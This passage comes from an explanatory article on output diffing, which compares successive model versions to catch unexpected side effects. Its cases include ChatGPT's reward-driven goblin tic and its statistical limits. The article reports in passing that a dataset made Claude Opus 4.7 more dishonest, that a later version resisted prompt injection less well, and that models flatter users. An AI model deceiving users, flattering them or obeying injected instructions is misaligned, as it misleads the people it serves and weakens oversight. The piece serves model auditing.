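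The reply is less convincing for the themes about power, deception and oversight. Those hypotheses come mostly from prompts that ask about these topics, and any difference between two answers about escaping a sandbox is likely to be described in terms of escape. The prompts don't determine the answer, but they do suggest the vocabulary. A theme found on unrelated prompts, such as the political drift, is therefore better evidence that the method can find effects its designers didn't expect.

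### What developers found in 2026

Two developers have published accounts of side effects they hadn't foreseen in their own models. One of these side effects was trivial. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of the answers but 66.7 percent of the mentions, so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in the rest.

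ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins spread to other settings. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* explains that a reward signal in training scored answers with such creatures higher than similar answers without them. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI and some users noticed a larger rise in these mentions after the release of GPT-5.4, and that the resulting investigation found the first link to the cause. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company searched GPT-5.5's training data and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too.

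Output diffing could easily have missed the goblins in a small sample. Suppose one answer in 10,000 mentioned them before GPT-5.1. After a 175 percent rise, the rate would be 2.75 in 10,000, and a sample of 1,000 answers would have only a 24 percent chance of containing even one mention. Counting words would work better. Detecting the rise would take about 76,000 answers from each version for one word chosen in advance, or roughly 380,000 when checking 50,000 words at once. That is far more than a proposer could practically read, but software can easily count words in that many logged answers. A proposer would have had a better chance if the tester had included the Nerdy personality in the prompts.

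The other side effect was more serious. Ye and colleagues report that Anthropic discovered only after deployment that a business-skills dataset had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* reports that Anthropic left that training out of the next version, along with training on resisting adversarial agents. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new model was somewhat worse at resisting prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads), and he thinks the missing training is the likely cause.

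Anthropic compares successive models on measures chosen beforehand. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports a wide range of pre-release evaluations, including ones for biological and chemical risks, automated AI research and misalignment. Its announcement, *Claude Opus 4.8*, reports substantially lower rates of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, than in Opus 4.7. These comparisons can show that a known problem has shrunk, but not that a new kind of problem has appeared.

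Developers seem rarely, if ever, to publish reports of letting a proposer search freely for differences between their own successive releases, though they may do this privately. Google DeepMind has built an investigator for the task, and its tests on planted behaviours are public. The clearest published comparison of two successive commercial models is by outsiders, Kempf and colleagues, who worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They recommend the method for pre-release checks and for external testers, but say that nobody has tested it rigorously enough to rely on it alone in a safety audit.

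### Faults that both versions share

A comparison can show only what differs. If the reference model and the new model both flatter the user in 30 percent of their answers, flattery won't appear in the report. If the new model's rate is 33 percent, the report may describe a three-point increase, which sounds like a small problem. A developer who wants to know whether the new model is safe also has to test it on its own.

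Comparing each version only with the one before it can also hide slow growth. Suppose a habit appears in 1, 2, 3 and 4 percent of the answers from four successive versions. With a verifier that makes no mistakes, detecting the increase from the third version to the fourth takes about 4,200 answers from each, for an 80 percent chance of success at the usual 5 percent threshold. Detecting the increase from the first to the fourth takes about 330 from each. The goblin habit grew over several releases in this way, so a developer should also compare new versions with a much older one, or at least with its saved answers.

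Comparing a model with one from another company could reveal faults that its whole family shares, but it would also turn up many harmless differences. The choice of evaluator models matters too. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that agreement among the evaluators in Anthropic's report may reflect shared assumptions, because they come largely from the same model family as Opus. Dunlap and colleagues suspected a similar blind spot in their GPT proposer, which missed two weaknesses of GPT models.

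### Differences that training didn't cause

Two sets of answers can also differ because of how the testers ran the models. Many services use nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. Pope and colleagues set this threshold to 95 percent and the temperature to 1 for both models.

The three tokens in the earlier example have probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent at a temperature of 1. The first two add up to 91 percent, so the software can still draw the third. At a temperature of 0.5, the first two add up to 98 percent, and the software never draws the third. If that token began a piece of bad advice, a tester who ran two copies with identical weights, one at each temperature, would see the advice in 9 percent of the answers at a temperature of 1 and in none at 0.5.

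Compression can have a similar effect. Pope and colleagues saved memory by storing most of each model's weights as 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the originals. Compressing both models the same way helps keep the comparison fair, but it might damage one more than the other and create differences that don't exist between the full versions. The prompt template, the fixed text around the user's message, can also matter. One model may have been trained throughout on a format that is unfamiliar to the other, whose confused answers can then look like a change in character.

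Outsiders who use an API often can't see these settings. They may also mistake a change in the product for a change in the model. OpenAI's chart of goblin mentions in everyday use shows a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking because OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. Someone who compared that model's answers from before and after mid-March might have attributed the drop to new training.

Even when training did cause a difference, the comparison doesn't identify which part of the training was responsible. OpenAI had to examine its reward signals and training data to explain the goblins. Retraining without the suspected part gives stronger evidence if little else changes. A new commercial release usually changes many things at once, so the link between Opus 4.8's missing training and its weaker resistance to prompt injection remains a guess.

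A side effect may also come from chance in the training. Pope and colleagues repeated their comparisons three times with very similar results, but they compared the same changed models each time. This shows that the method is stable, but not that editing the same ten facts into another copy of Llama, perhaps in a different order, would produce the same drift towards Albania. For a small fine-tuning run, a developer could train two or three copies with the examples in different orders and compare each with the reference model. A side effect that appears in every copy probably comes from the data, while one that appears in a single copy may be due to chance, though users of that copy would still encounter it.
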